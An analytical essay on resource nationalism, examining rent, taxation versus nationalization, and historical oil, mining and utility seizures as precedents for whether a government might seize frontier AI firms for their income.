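# Resource nationalism and rent capture as an economic motive for seizing AI firms

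## What is resource nationalism, and what are the rents it seeks?

Resource nationalism is a state's effort to take more of the income from the natural resources on its territory, or more control over them. These resources are mostly oil, gas and minerals, extracted mostly by private and often foreign companies. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative's *How the global pandemic has shaped resource nationalism* (2022) lists forms ranging from higher government revenue and windfall taxes to nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. Scholars do not agree on a more precise definition. According to Ostrowski's *The twilight of resource nationalism* (2023), economists and consultants describe it as a shift of control away from foreign and private companies and treat it as a risk to investors, while development scholars describe it as a strategy for keeping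 more of the returns in the country.

Governments have often taken over oil companies, mines and utilities when no war was in prospect. A frontier AI firm, meaning a company that develops the most capable general AI models, owns no oil or ore, but if a few such firms came to earn a large share of national income, a government might want them for the same reasons it once wanted an oil company. The question is whether those reasons alone could ever be enough to make it seize them. "Seizing" can mean several things here. A state could take the firm's equity, and with it the profits and the power to appoint the board. It could take the data centres, the buildings full of chips on which the models run, or the models themselves, which are files that engineers can copy. Or it could take only the income and leave everything else in place. Most people would call that last option a tax, but it may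 work just as well for a government that wants only money.

### Rent and quasi-rent

Economic rent is income from an asset above what it takes to keep the asset in use. For example, a barrel of oil might sell for $80. Crews, power and transport cost $8. Another $7 pays back what the company spent on finding and drilling the field, and $5 is the normal return on that money, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. These add up to $20, the lowest price at which anyone would have developed the field, so the other $60 is rent.

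In principle, a state can take nearly all of the $60 without changing the company's behavior, since the company still covers every cost and earns what it could have earned elsewhere. *Progressive Taxation of Extractive Resources as Second-Best Optimal Policy* (Wen, 2018) calls such a tax neutral, provided it falls only on rent. That is hard to achieve because, as *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (Boadway and Keen, 2009) points out, a tax office has to allow for the extra return that investors demand for risk and for the part of profit that rewards good management. The same paper explains that rent survives only when something is in fixed supply, because otherwise new firms would normally enter and push the price down until the surplus disappeared. In oil, the fixed factor is good geology. In other industries, it may be protected intellectual property, a better location, superior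 management or a barrier to competition.

Once the well is drilled, the money for exploration and drilling is gone, and the company will keep pumping as long as the price covers the $8 of running costs. Its income above running costs, called the quasi-rent, is $72. The company needed $12 of that to justify drilling the well, though after the drilling the whole $72 looks like free money. A government that takes all of it loses no oil today but loses the next field, because investors now expect to forfeit the $12 there as well. Political scientists use the term "obsolescing bargain" for the investor's loss of bargaining power once its capital is in the ground. A government that takes only the $60 need not lose anything if investors trust it to stop there.

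Failed searches make the gap much wider. Boadway and Keen suppose that a search costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of finding deposits worth $160 million, which for simplicity cost nothing to extract. Ten searches cost $100 million and on average produce one find, so the rent is $60 million. A finance ministry that looks only at the successful company might let it keep $10 million to cover its costs and tax away the other $150 million. Explorers would then lose an average of $9 million per search and would stop searching. Boadway and Keen compare exploration with research and development, where a successful product also looks enormously profitable if one ignores the projects that failed.

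### The forms of taking

The table shows six ways of taking income from the $80 barrel, each applied separately and at illustrative rates. It lists them in order of how far the state intrudes on the owner. The amounts taken depend on the rates, so they do not rise steadily with the degree of intrusion.

| Form | How it works | State's income per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty | 12.5% of sales, whatever the costs | $10.00 |
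| Profit tax | 30% of the $65 left after running costs and the payback of capital | $19.50 |
| Windfall tax | An extra charge in good times, here half of any price above $60 | $10.00 |
| Free or discounted state shares | 20% of the shares for nothing, and so 20% of the $65 | $13.00 |
| Majority stake | 51% of the shares, here also for nothing, and the choice of management | $33.15 |
| Full expropriation | The whole business, here without payment | $72.00 |

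A royalty is the crudest of these. A barrel with total costs of $75 yields only $5 of rent, so a $10 royalty makes it unprofitable and the oil stays in the ground. Governments still like royalties because the money arrives from the first day of production, the charge is fairly easy to administer, and companies have fewer ways to avoid it than to avoid a tax on profit (Benninger, Devlin and colleagues, *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, 2024). Governments can use royalties outside mining too. The US government's 25 percent cut of the chip designer Nvidia's sales to China, reported in Shaping Tomorrow's *The State as Shareholder* (2026), is in form a royalty, since it falls on sales and involves no ownership.

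An ordinary profit tax does less damage because firms can deduct their costs, but unlike a pure rent tax, it usually still falls on the $5 of normal return.

State shares can bring in the same money as a tax. Under an arrangement called carried interest, the state pays for its stake later, out of its share of the profits. Boadway and Keen (2014), in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources*, note that this is in effect a rent tax, provided the state also pays interest on its contribution. Shares also give the state a vote, and a majority of shares gives it command. So each step down the table gives a government more control, but not necessarily more revenue. Only the last step, expropriation, clearly brings in a different kind of money. Expropriation is a forced transfer of property, whether or not the state pays in full, and it can capture the whole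 quasi-rent, including the $12 that investors put in and expected back. The figure of $72 assumes that the state pays nothing and runs the field as well as its former owners did.

### Government take

Government take is the share of a project's profit that reaches the state through royalties, taxes and ownership together. Benninger and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund, calculate it over the project's whole life:

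Government take = present value of government revenue ÷ present value of (sales − exploration − development and replacement capital − operating costs − closing down the site)

In present value terms, a dollar due in ten years counts for less than a dollar today. If the state charges both the royalty and the profit tax from the table, and lets the company deduct the royalty from its taxable profit, it collects $10 in royalty and 30 percent of the remaining $55, or $16.50, for a total of $26.50. If the discount rate equals the normal return, discounting removes the $5 of normal return from the fraction's denominator and leaves the $60 of rent. Government take is then $26.50 divided by $60, or 44 percent.

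Other denominators are also used, and they change the result. Benninger and colleagues also describe a "share of total benefits", which does not deduct capital spending. For the same barrel, this means dividing by the quasi-rent of $72, which gives 37 percent. *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2007), from the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, first describes take as a percentage of the value of the oil produced, which would make it 33 percent, but then gives an example based on cash flow. Published figures from different authors may therefore not be comparable.

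The state's take also depends on the oil price. Under the same rules, it is 55 percent when oil sells for $40 and 42 percent when it sells for $120, so the state's share falls just as the company's profits become conspicuous. Many specialists therefore recommend progressive regimes, in which rates rise with profitability, partly because they expect such regimes to reduce popular pressure for expropriation in a boom. Wen argues that a settlement's stability depends instead on the level of the take. If a field could bear a take of 70 percent, citizens have good reason to complain about a regime that collects 40 percent in ordinary times and 50 percent in good ones, even though its rate rises with profits.

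The studies that GAO collected, most of them from 2006 or earlier, put the government take at about 40 percent in the deep water of the US Gulf, 76 percent in Norway and around 90 percent in Venezuela. The Norwegian figure comes from an oil company's testimony on a proposed tax in Alaska, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that a state can collect three quarters of the profit while private companies continue to work the fields.

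### Why a state would want to own the firm

If taxes can capture most of the rent, a government that takes ownership may have another motive. Four motives recur. The fiscal motive is to raise state revenue. The distributive motive is to change who gets the firm's income, through dividends to citizens, lower prices or jobs. The control or sovereignty motive is to decide how the asset is run, or at least to keep foreigners from deciding. The military motive is to use the firm's product in war or deny it to an enemy.

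Two questions help separate these motives. Would the state still want the firm if it earned nothing? Would it still want the firm if it had no military use? A treasury seeking revenue would answer no to the first and yes to the second, while a defence ministry would answer yes to the first and no to the second. A government concerned with sovereignty would answer yes to both.

A state company that sells electricity cheaply or keeps extra workers on the payroll may report no profit because the government is already handing out the rent. For the distributive motive, "earned nothing" therefore has to mean that there was no surplus to share. Even without a surplus, a government might keep a mine open for the jobs at the taxpayer's expense, which is distribution but not rent capture.

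American policy on critical minerals illustrates the test. According to Phenomenal World (2026), US agencies have committed about $25 billion since July 2025 to finance mining firms and projects, at home and abroad, for minerals the government considers essential to national security and the economy. The state is spending money to secure supplies, and it would presumably want the mines even if they never paid a dividend. By contrast, its cut of Nvidia's Chinese sales would be worth nothing to the treasury if those sales stopped.

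Kennedy and Tiede, in a 2011 study that Ostrowski reviews, argued that if governments had wanted revenue, a tax that raised the same sum would often have satisfied them. They examined oil nationalizations from 1960 to 2006, found little sign that high prices caused them, and concluded that governments mainly wanted strategic control and links to the rest of the economy. This is a serious reason not to treat every takeover in a boom as an attempt to capture rent, but it is not decisive, because a state that cannot audit a foreign company's books may be unable to raise the same sum through tax.

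Researchers can also look at which firms a state takes over. Chernykh (2011), in *Profit or politics*, studied 153 of the largest Russian companies during the takeovers of 2004 to 2008. Domestically owned, formerly privatized firms in strategic sectors ran the highest risk, which suggests that the state wanted control. But corporate tax evasion, a fiscal grievance, also played a part, and real cases tend to involve mixed motives like these.

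### Four waves

Nationalizations cluster in time. Mulder (2026), in *The New Wave of Nationalization*, counts four waves in the past century, across all industries:

- **1931–38.** During the Depression, governments took over banks and industry, often to prevent collapse. Bolivia and Mexico took foreign oil companies.
- **1945–52.** Britain, France and many others nationalized coal, electricity, transport and much else. In Europe the former owners were mainly the countries' own citizens.
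- **1970–79.** Commodity exporters, many of them newly independent, took over foreign-owned oil and minerals. At the peak in 1975, 28 countries carried out 83 expropriations.
- **2020 to the present.** Commodities, mining and utilities are the main targets.

Rent is part of Mulder's explanation because rising commodity prices make governments more tempted to take a larger share of export revenue, and one country's success encourages others. Inflation also encourages nationalization by reducing the real cost of compensating owners, while investors' ability to move capital quickly discourages it. Ostrowski objects to this kind of account, at least for oil and minerals, arguing that the upheavals of the 1960s and 1970s belonged to decolonization and resemble later disputes only if one plays down the politics. Mulder also gives decolonization a large role in the 1970s, so the two positions partly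 agree. The rescue of a bankrupt bank in 1931 plainly had little to do with capturing rent, so the existence of four waves does not show that the fiscal motive drove them all.

The same problem affects the largest number in the current debate. Mulder reports that governments nationalized between $239 billion and $544 billion of assets from 2016 to 2026, and notes that the valuations are in dispute. The period also starts four years before the wave it is meant to illustrate. Russia's seizures since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, at more than $48 billion, would make up between 9 and 20 percent of the total. OSW's *Putin’s elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025) gives a similar value, about $50 billion by June 2025, and less than half of that had belonged to foreigners. Mulder's examples of the current wave also include British railways, French and German power companies, and an American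 stake in the rare earth producer MP Materials that Shaping Tomorrow puts at only 15 percent. Mulder's total does not separate the governments that wanted income from those that were keeping a service running, securing a supply or fighting a war.

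## Did past nationalizations of oil, mines and utilities happen for the money?

Governments' reasons for taking particular firms have to be studied case by case. One question is whether the state would still have wanted the firm without its earnings or its military use. Another is whether it could have had the money without taking the firm. Some governments turned down generous offers, which suggests they wanted more than revenue.

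### Iran, 1951

In 1901 the British investor William Knox D'Arcy bought a sixty-year right to Persia's oil for cash, shares and 16 percent of future profits. His prospectors struck oil in 1908, and his backers set up the company later called Anglo-Iranian and now called BP. The British government later acquired 51 percent of it. Iran could not check the profit figures. By the end of the 1920s, Iran's royalties were considerably smaller than the tax the company paid in London, according to *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, a history from Britain's foreign ministry.

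A new agreement in 1933 therefore tied Iran's income to measures that were harder to manipulate. Iran would get four shillings for every ton of oil, plus a fifth of the ordinary dividend above a threshold, and at least £750,000 a year. In *The obsolescing bargain model and oil*, Abdelrehim and Toms (2016) used the company's annual reports to work out who received the profit under these terms. The British government's share in the table includes both its taxes and its part of what remained for shareholders.

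| Year | Profit | Iran | British government | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | £8.0 million | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 1939 | £6.8 million | 41% | 36% | 24% |
| 1945 | £13.8 million | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 1947 | £37.2 million | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| 1950 | £83.6 million | 19% | 64% | 16% |

The fixed royalty protected Iran in poor years but kept its income from keeping pace when profits rose. Between 1945 and 1950, Anglo-Iranian's profits rose sixfold, while Iran's income rose not quite threefold. Higher dividends should have made up some of the difference, but Britain was holding down wages at home and wanted companies to hold down dividends too. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Anglo-Iranian not to raise its dividend, which froze that part of Iran's oil income for three years. In 1947 the company paid £15.3 million in British tax, while Iran received £7.1 million in royalties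 and dividends and £0.8 million in tax. When Iran's adviser, the French law professor Gilbert Gidel, asked to see the books, the company refused.

The grievance was about money, and the sums were large for Iran. Time's *Iran Troubled Oil* put the royalties at a sixth to a fifth of the government's annual revenue. But the company eventually offered more. By its own account in *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*, it proposed talks on an equal split of profits, with £5 million in advance and £2 million a month for the rest of 1951, but the prime minister, General Razmara, refused to make the offer public. Half of the 1950 profit would have given Iran about £42 million instead of £16 million if the split covered the whole company and was calculated before British tax, which is far from certain. According to the International Court of Justice's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1951),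 parliament approved the principle of nationalization in March, and the law to carry it out followed on 28 April. Iraq, which did not nationalize then, had received a 50-50 offer within a day of hinting that it might, as Time's *Iraq 50-50* reported.

Iran did not do the same because Mohammad Mossadegh, the nationalist who became prime minister that spring, and his supporters did not believe that a company controlled by the British government would pay them honestly under any formula. *Oil Nationalization and Managerial Response*, by Abdelrehim, Maltby and Toms, lists discrimination against Iranian employees alongside the division of profits among the stated grounds for nationalization. Abdelrehim and Toms conclude that the company's control of the accounts strengthened its bargaining position for years but then provoked the takeover, because Iran had no ordinary way to contest the figures.

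Nationalizing its oil brought Iran very little money. British technicians left, Britain organized an embargo, and output fell by well over 90 percent. After a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Mossadegh in 1953, a consortium of foreign companies ran the fields. Iran kept formal ownership and received half the profits, roughly what it could have had in 1951. There would have been much less to fight about without the profits, but the government gave up a fifth of its revenue for control, so money cannot have been its only motive.

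### Mexico, 1938

Mexico's takeover of its oil industry began as a pay dispute. The constitution of 1917 had declared the subsoil the property of the nation, and American and British companies had spent twenty years resisting the implications for them. In 1937 the oil workers went on strike. A labor board awarded them about 26 million pesos a year, some $7 million, after government experts found that the companies could afford it. The companies appealed, lost in the Supreme Court in March 1938, and still would not comply. President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them on 18 March, despite a late offer to pay the full award.

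The industry was profitable but not booming, with output at about a quarter of its 1921 peak. The disputed sum would have gone to the workers rather than the treasury, so the dispute began over how to divide the industry's earnings. By the end it was about whether a foreign company had to obey a Mexican court, which a bigger payment could not settle.

The companies responded with a boycott, and Mexico lost many of its export customers. Pemex, the new state company, turned to the home market and sold fuel cheaply to Mexican industry and drivers. For several decades, the country gained cheap fuel and jobs from the industry, but not much revenue for the budget. This fits a government that wanted to control the industry and distribute its income differently, rather than to raise cash.

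### Venezuela and Bolivia

Venezuela's government was taking most of the profits from its oil long before it owned the oil companies. A 1948 tax law guaranteed it at least half, an arrangement that Saudi Arabia and others soon copied. The government raised taxes again in 1958 and repeatedly after 1970, and by the mid-1970s it was collecting around nine tenths of the profits. When it nationalized the industry on 1 January 1976, paying about $1 billion in compensation, it had little rent left to gain.

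The state lacked a say in the industry's future. The main concessions were due to expire in 1983, and a 1971 law required the companies to hand over their equipment at that point, so they had little reason to invest in the meantime. Output fell by more than a third between 1970 and 1975, partly because the government itself wanted to conserve oil. The companies' bargaining position was weak, the price of oil had just quadrupled, and parties across the spectrum regarded ownership as a matter of national independence. High prices made the takeover affordable and may have hastened it, but it would have made little sense as an attempt to raise revenue.

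The second Venezuelan takeover had more to do with income. In the 1990s foreign companies invested well over $10 billion in turning the very heavy crude of the Orinoco Belt into exportable oil. Their terms included a royalty of only 1 percent in the early years. Oil prices then rose several-fold. Hugo Chávez's government raised the royalty to 16.7 percent in 2004 and to about a third in 2006, and in 2007 it required the companies to give the state oil company, PDVSA, at least 60 percent of each project. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, while Chevron, Total, BP and Statoil accepted smaller shares.

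This is close to a textbook obsolescing bargain, because the capital was already sunk and the oil price was high. Even so, the government started with the easiest way to get more money, which was raising the royalty. The shares added dividends and, above all, control of a company that Chávez was already using to pay for clinics, food subsidies and housing outside the ordinary budget. Output later fell badly, so the extra income did not last.

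Bolivia's government wanted a larger share of the income from gas, and mostly took only that. Companies had paid a royalty of 18 percent on large gas discoveries from the 1990s, under a law designed to attract investors. Protests brought down one president in 2003, and in May 2005 a new law raised the state's share to 50 percent of the value of production. A second president resigned the following month. On 1 May 2006 President Evo Morales announced nationalization, sent soldiers to the gas fields, and raised the state's share at the two largest fields from 50 to 82 percent while the companies negotiated new contracts.

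This was 82 percent of sales, before any costs. On the $80 barrel of the last section, it would leave the company with $14.40. That is enough to cover the $8 of running costs, so production would continue, but less than the $20 a company would have needed to expect before drilling. Gas fields have different costs, but the foreign companies at Bolivia's largest fields faced the same choice and stayed, signing new contracts in October 2006. The state also bought control of several pipeline, refining and production companies that it had privatized in the 1990s.

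Bolivia's gas revenue rose several-fold within a few years, though some of the increase came from the 2005 law and better export prices rather than the nationalization decree. The government spent part of the money on payments to schoolchildren and the elderly, so the motive was to redistribute money as well as to raise it. Despite the talk of sovereignty and the televised images of soldiers, the main change was in who received the money.

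### Chile's copper

By 1970 copper earned about three quarters of Chile's export income, and two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, had built the largest mines. In 1967 President Eduardo Frei's government began by buying 51 percent of El Teniente, Kennecott's mine, and lowering the tax on it in return for new investment. The copper price then climbed during the Vietnam War. By most accounts Kennecott earned more from its 49 percent under the new terms than it had from owning the whole mine.

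This was politically disastrous for the deal's negotiators. Frei renegotiated in 1969 and obtained 51 percent of Anaconda's main mines, with an extra levy when prices were high. By then both large parties were campaigning for complete nationalization. Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 and called copper the wages of Chile. In July 1971 Congress unanimously approved the takeover, on terms that would leave Anaconda and Kennecott without compensation for their mines.

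Money had a lot to do with Chile's nationalization of its copper mines, especially the memory of the late 1960s, when a deal that looked fair turned out to favor the company. But the state already owned half of the mines and taxed the rest, and the copper price had fallen by about a quarter since 1970, so Congress was not reacting to profits in the year of the vote. Chilean politicians also wanted to decide how fast the mines expanded and where the copper went. Conservatives voted in favor too. Many were landowners who had seen little reason to defend American companies since Washington began encouraging land reform.

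The armed forces overthrew Allende in 1973 and privatized much of the economy, but they kept the mines state-owned. A law reserved a tenth of the state company's export sales for military purchases, so the military benefited from the rent.

### Uranium in Niger

The motive is harder to determine in the most recent mining case. The French state-owned company Orano and its predecessors had mined uranium in Niger for half a century. Caixin Global reports that the military government that took power in 2023 revoked Orano's rights to the Imouraren deposit in 2024 and nationalized the Somair mine in mid-2025.

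Niger already owned about 37 percent of Somair. It complained that Orano had taken 86 percent of the uranium produced since 1971 while holding 63 percent of the shares. Uranium prices had also risen sharply, so money was at stake. But the same government had expelled French troops, and after the coup it kept the border with Benin closed, even though that was the usual export route. The mine piled up uranium that it could not ship, which suggests that revenue was not the government's only motive.

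The state now holds the mine, and Caixin Global says the junta ignored an arbitration ruling that barred the transfer of the seized uranium. Any buyer would face Orano's claim to it. On the evidence so far, the junta seized the mine mainly to break with France, and secondarily for the prospect of income.

Neighboring Mali behaved differently. In 2025 a Malian court put the Canadian company Barrick's largest gold mines in the country under a state-appointed administrator, during a dispute over back taxes and a new mining code. That November Barrick settled, reportedly for about $430 million, and got the mines back. Gold prices were at record highs when the government gave up the mines, so it was presumably after the payment.

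### Prussia's railways

A railway cannot be moved either, but unlike an oil field, it has many customers who vote and complain. In October 1879, when Prussia had both state and private railways, its government asked parliament for permission to buy four of the big private lines. In *ドイツにおける鉄道国有化*, a study of railway nationalization in Germany, Yamada (1987) names the four lines and stresses how much the purchases mattered to the state's finances.

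Chancellor Otto von Bismarck had first wanted the new German Empire to control the railways. According to Banzawa (2012), *What caused the failure of nationalisation of the railway system in Germany?*, that plan failed in the 1870s because the other German states would not give up their lines. Banzawa also blames a small and badly organized imperial railway office. *Bismarck promotes cohesive national finance* (2018), a popular history, adds that parliament feared 800 million marks of railway revenue would make the imperial government independent of parliament.

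Members of parliament had good reason to worry that railway profits would weaken their control over the government. A parliament controls a government mainly through its power to refuse new taxes, and a surplus from fares and freight raises money without one, even if members still vote on the railway's accounts. As Prussia's prime minister, Bismarck had already governed for four years in the 1860s without an approved budget. In 1865 he had raised money by giving up the state's right to buy out the Cologne–Minden railway, one of the four lines he was now buying.

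The government's published case, which appeared in English in 1880 as the Railroad Gazette's *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership*, concentrated instead on duplicated lines, confusing freight rates, secret rebates to favored shippers and the army's need for railways. The cabinet also objected that cheap freight rates on imports could cancel out protective customs duties, which mattered in 1879 because Bismarck had just raised those duties. It said it would not simply regulate the companies because their charters protected their existing rights, new technology kept making the rules outdated, and some lines were so short of money that enforcing the rules would have bankrupted them.

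In the decades before 1914 the railways returned large surpluses to the Prussian treasury, but that does not prove that the surpluses were the aim. Prussia would have wanted the trunk lines for its army even if they had only broken even, so the military and control motives were sufficient on their own. The historians in Banzawa's survey interpret the takeover differently. Japanese Marxists long held that it was done for the army's sake. Rainer Fremdling doubts that it made the railways any more efficient, and Dieter Ziegler sees it as part of the rise of a state that intervened in the economy generally.

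### Britain's telegraphs

Britain bought its telegraph companies partly because an official had promised that they would make money. Both the companies' profits and complaints about them were growing fast in the 1860s. BT's *Private telegraph companies* mentions errors, delays and high prices. Frank Ives Scudamore, a senior official at the Post Office, argued that one public network could serve many more places at a low uniform price and still earn a surplus. *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* (1980) reports that he projected a surplus of £280,000 a year.

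Parliament passed the purchase acts in 1868 and 1869, and the Post Office took over the telegraphs in 1870. The government had agreed to pay the main companies twenty times their latest annual profit, so much of any future gain went to the sellers. It also had to compensate more than thirty railway companies, whose land carried the wires. The estimated cost in 1869 was £6.7 million, but the final capital bill, including extensions and pensions, was £10.9 million.

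Scudamore was right about demand, and the number of telegrams roughly quadrupled in ten years. But the Post Office ran a bigger network than the companies had, employed more people and paid them better, and it carried newspaper telegrams at a price that *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* calls absurdly low. In 1900–01 the service lost about £238,000, and interest on the purchase debt added £295,000. In Hansard (1929), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister responsible put the total loss, including interest, at about £21.8 million for 1870 to 1912 and another £24 million by 1928. The service had last run a surplus in 1871.

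The petitions to Parliament help show who wanted the takeover. Of those in favor, 297 came from the press, 64 from public bodies and 32 from chambers of commerce, while 329 shareholders petitioned against. The users wanted cheaper telegrams and got them. Scudamore regarded profit as secondary to the social and commercial benefits. Still, the promised surplus made the purchase easy to vote for, and Parliament probably would not have approved one expected to lose £45 million. The fiscal argument was sincere enough but wrong, and the rent went to newspapers, telegram senders and staff.

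### Britain after 1945

The Labour government elected in 1945 did not expect to make much money from the industries it nationalized. Some 800 companies ran the coal industry, many with old pits and a bitter history with their miners, and the railways were worn out after six years of war. Labour wanted to reorganize and invest in both, treat the workers better and keep supplies cheap. The new public corporations were required only to cover their costs over a run of years. The National Coal Board often sold coal for less than it could have charged during the shortage, and the railways were soon losing money.

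The electricity industry was healthier and more fragmented. It had about 560 suppliers in 1947, and local councils already owned most of them, so nationalization largely moved assets within the public sector. Merging the suppliers into regional boards allowed common standards, larger power stations and connections to farms that a small company would not have found profitable. If the government had wanted revenue, it could have taxed the private suppliers without taking over the council-owned ones.

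Herbert Morrison, who had directed much of this program, was Foreign Secretary when Iran took over Anglo-Iranian. His government, which could hardly object to nationalization in principle, objected to losing the oil, the sterling and the taxes. Britain's fiscal interest in the dispute was at least as plain as Iran's.

### Profitable firms and failing ones

A state that rescues a failing company takes on losses at first, so the hope of capturing rent cannot explain much about these rescues. The clearest examples come from the Depression. Mulder reports that the German state took over more than half of the country's bank capital in the 1930s, and that Italy nationalized 20 percent of private industrial and financial assets between 1931 and 1933. Some of these governments later sold what they had taken, as one would expect if they had never wanted to own it.

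The takeovers in this section mostly involved working businesses, though few governments struck at the very top of the market.

| Takeover | Condition of the business | Main motives |
|---|---|---|
| Prussian railways, from 1879 | Sound main lines, some weak smaller ones | Control, military, fiscal |
| British telegraphs, 1870 | Profits rising fast | Distributive, fiscal |
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Profitable, far below peak output | Distributive, control |
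| British coal and railways, 1947–48 | Run down, in need of investment | Control, distributive |
| Iranian oil, 1951 | Record profits | Control, fiscal |
| Chilean copper, 1971 | Profitable, just past a price peak | Control, fiscal |
| Venezuelan oil, 1976 | High prices, falling output and investment | Control |
| Bolivian gas, 2006 | High prices, capital already sunk | Fiscal, distributive |
| Venezuelan heavy oil, 2007 | High prices, capital already sunk | Fiscal, distributive, control |
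| Nigerien uranium, 2025 | High prices, exports blocked | Control, fiscal |

The nationalizations of British coal and railways come closest to being rescues, but most of the companies were not bankrupt, and Labour had wanted to nationalize both industries for decades. Some of Prussia's smaller private railway lines did need rescuing. Venezuela's 1976 oil nationalization is hard to classify because the industry was declining while the oil price was at a record high, and the approaching end of the companies' concessions had caused much of the decline.

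### How much the money explains

Money appears to have been the main motive in Bolivia and in Mali's dispute with Barrick, but neither government ended up taking the business from its operator. Bolivia changed the terms, and Mali returned the mines. Income was a large part of the reason in Venezuela in 2007, but the government had already raised the royalty before it demanded control. In the other cases, governments wanted income along with something a tax could not supply, such as a say over investment, obedience to the courts, cheap telegrams or the departure of a foreign power.

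Ten cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often this happens, and they leave out governments that only raised a tax. They do suggest that a government interested only in income will usually look for a way to get it without running the firm. Iran is the most important exception. The owner there controlled the accounts and answered to another state, so Iranians could not count on receiving more money even when they were due more on paper. What looks like a desire for control may therefore have been partly a desire to be paid. The same may be true of Chile after its experience in 1967.

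Historians and economists disagree about how to interpret these mixed motives. The economists Ostrowski criticizes attribute the takeovers of both the 1970s and the 2000s to high prices and sunk capital. Bolivia in 2006 and the Orinoco in 2007 fit their account well. Ostrowski attributes the earlier takeovers to decolonization and the later ones to a dispute between free-market and state-led economics. Decolonization explains Iran's quarrel with a company controlled by the British government much better than prices do, even though Iran was never formally a colony. It also better explains Chile's unanimous vote, which came after the copper price had fallen. Paul Stevens, one of the writers Ostrowski discusses, adds that from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s governments of most kinds thought the state should run major industries. If so, some of these governments may never have seriously compared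 ownership with a higher tax, and their choice of ownership is weaker evidence of a need for money than it seems.

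## When does a government seize a firm instead of taxing it?

A government that can tax away most of a rent has no financial need to own the firm that earns it. Private companies usually run oil fields better than state managers do, so a treasury should prefer to let the most efficient company do the work and then tax the profits. Yet the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin counted 73 nationalizations of foreign oil producers from 1960 to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs. They described this puzzle on the research website VoxEU. High oil prices do not obviously explain the seizures, because they make a field more valuable to tax as well as to seize. A tax rate that rose with the oil price would bring in the extra money and still leave companies a reason to drill.

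### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in 1971. It runs through several steps.

Before a mine exists, the government has a deposit that it cannot develop, and the company has money, engineers and customers. Nobody knows how much ore is there, and the company can take its money to another country, so the government offers a low royalty or a few years without tax. The company then has to spend most of the money before it sells anything. After that, its threat to leave is weaker, because it cannot take the shafts and the railway with it. If the mine succeeds, terms that were reasonable when nobody knew how much ore was there start to look too generous. Meanwhile, local engineers learn to run the mine, officials learn to read its accounts, and rival companies that would never have explored there offer to operate it. The government then demands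 new terms, and the company will accept them as long as it can still cover its running costs.

Rich countries with reliable courts also raise taxes on resource firms. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, note that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

Companies can protect themselves by investing in stages, because a government that wants the next stage has a reason to treat them well during the current one. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices had fallen and the government had introduced a new energy program. It later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive explained that the company wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

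Vernon's argument explains why the terms get worse for the company, but not why the government would seize the mine. A government with more bargaining power could take its larger share through taxes, as Britain did.

### A simple decision rule

A rough formula helps to show what else has to be true. Let *e* be the share of the firm's profit that would survive under state management, and *t* the share that the state already collects in tax. A government that cares only about revenue should then seize the firm if:

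present value of (*e* − *t*) × profit > compensation + penalties

The penalties include embargoes, lawsuits, lost aid and investment that other companies cancel. The rule reduces a long political struggle to four numbers and treats them as known.

Suppose the firm earns 100 a year forever. The state would keep 70 percent of that if it ran the firm itself, and it would collect 50 percent in tax if it didn't, so ownership would bring it an extra 20 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent income is worth ten times its annual amount, so the gain is worth 200. Compensation and penalties would total 250, so the state should leave the firm alone. The table shows the results when one or two of these numbers change.

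| Situation | Gain from seizing | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of 100, tax take of 50% | 200 | 250 | Tax |
| Profit doubles to 200 for good | 400 | 250 | Seize |
| Profit doubles for two years only | 235 | 250 | Tax |
| Profit of 200, tax take of 78% | −160 | 250 | Tax |

With a tax take of 50 percent, the state seizes the firm once profit passes 125 a year. A short boom is not enough to justify seizure, because two good years add only 35 to the gain. A government that seizes a firm in a boom must therefore expect high prices to last, or give this year's money much more weight than the formula does. The figure of 250 is also based on low compensation, since the owners' after-tax income of 50 a year would be worth 500 at the same discount rate.

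The last row uses Norway's 78 percent tax rate on petroleum profits, which combines the ordinary company tax of 22 percent with a special petroleum tax. When *t* is higher than *e*, seizure loses money at any level of profit, and a boom makes the loss bigger. Few countries could simply copy the rate. Companies accept it because they can write off their investments against the special tax at once, and the state pays them the value of any losses under that tax, so the state bears most of the cost of a dry well. A public board also sets the oil prices that companies must use in their tax returns, which stops them from selling oil cheaply to their own subsidiaries. Norway also owns a good deal of its petroleum industry. It founded the state company Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972 and still holds about two thirds of it, and it gained direct stakes in many fields by reserving shares in new licenses.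 It did not have to seize the foreign firms that were already there.

The rule misleadingly suggests that patient governments are the most likely to seize firms, since the gain in the first row doubles to 400 at a discount rate of 5 percent. This happens because the rule counts all the costs at the start and keeps *e* constant. In practice a state company can run for a while on wells and equipment that somebody else paid for. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the profit for three years and 40 percent from then on. Compared with a 50 percent tax, the state gains 40 a year for three years and then loses 10 a year forever. Before any compensation or penalties, that is worth −64 at a discount rate of 5 percent and +55 at 20 percent, so only the impatient government would seize the firm. The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi described this kind of trade when he told UC Santa Barbara's news service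 that nationalization is a gamble that brings a leader a lot of money now.

So the puzzle becomes narrower. If a higher tax would beat seizure, what stops a government from raising the tax?

### Promises that no court can enforce

A government may seize a firm instead of taxing it when neither side can trust the other to keep a tax agreement. A country's courts can hardly enforce a contract against their own government, and foreign courts have limited power over it. Thomas and Worrall (1994) asked which agreements would hold if each party kept its word only when doing so was in its interest.

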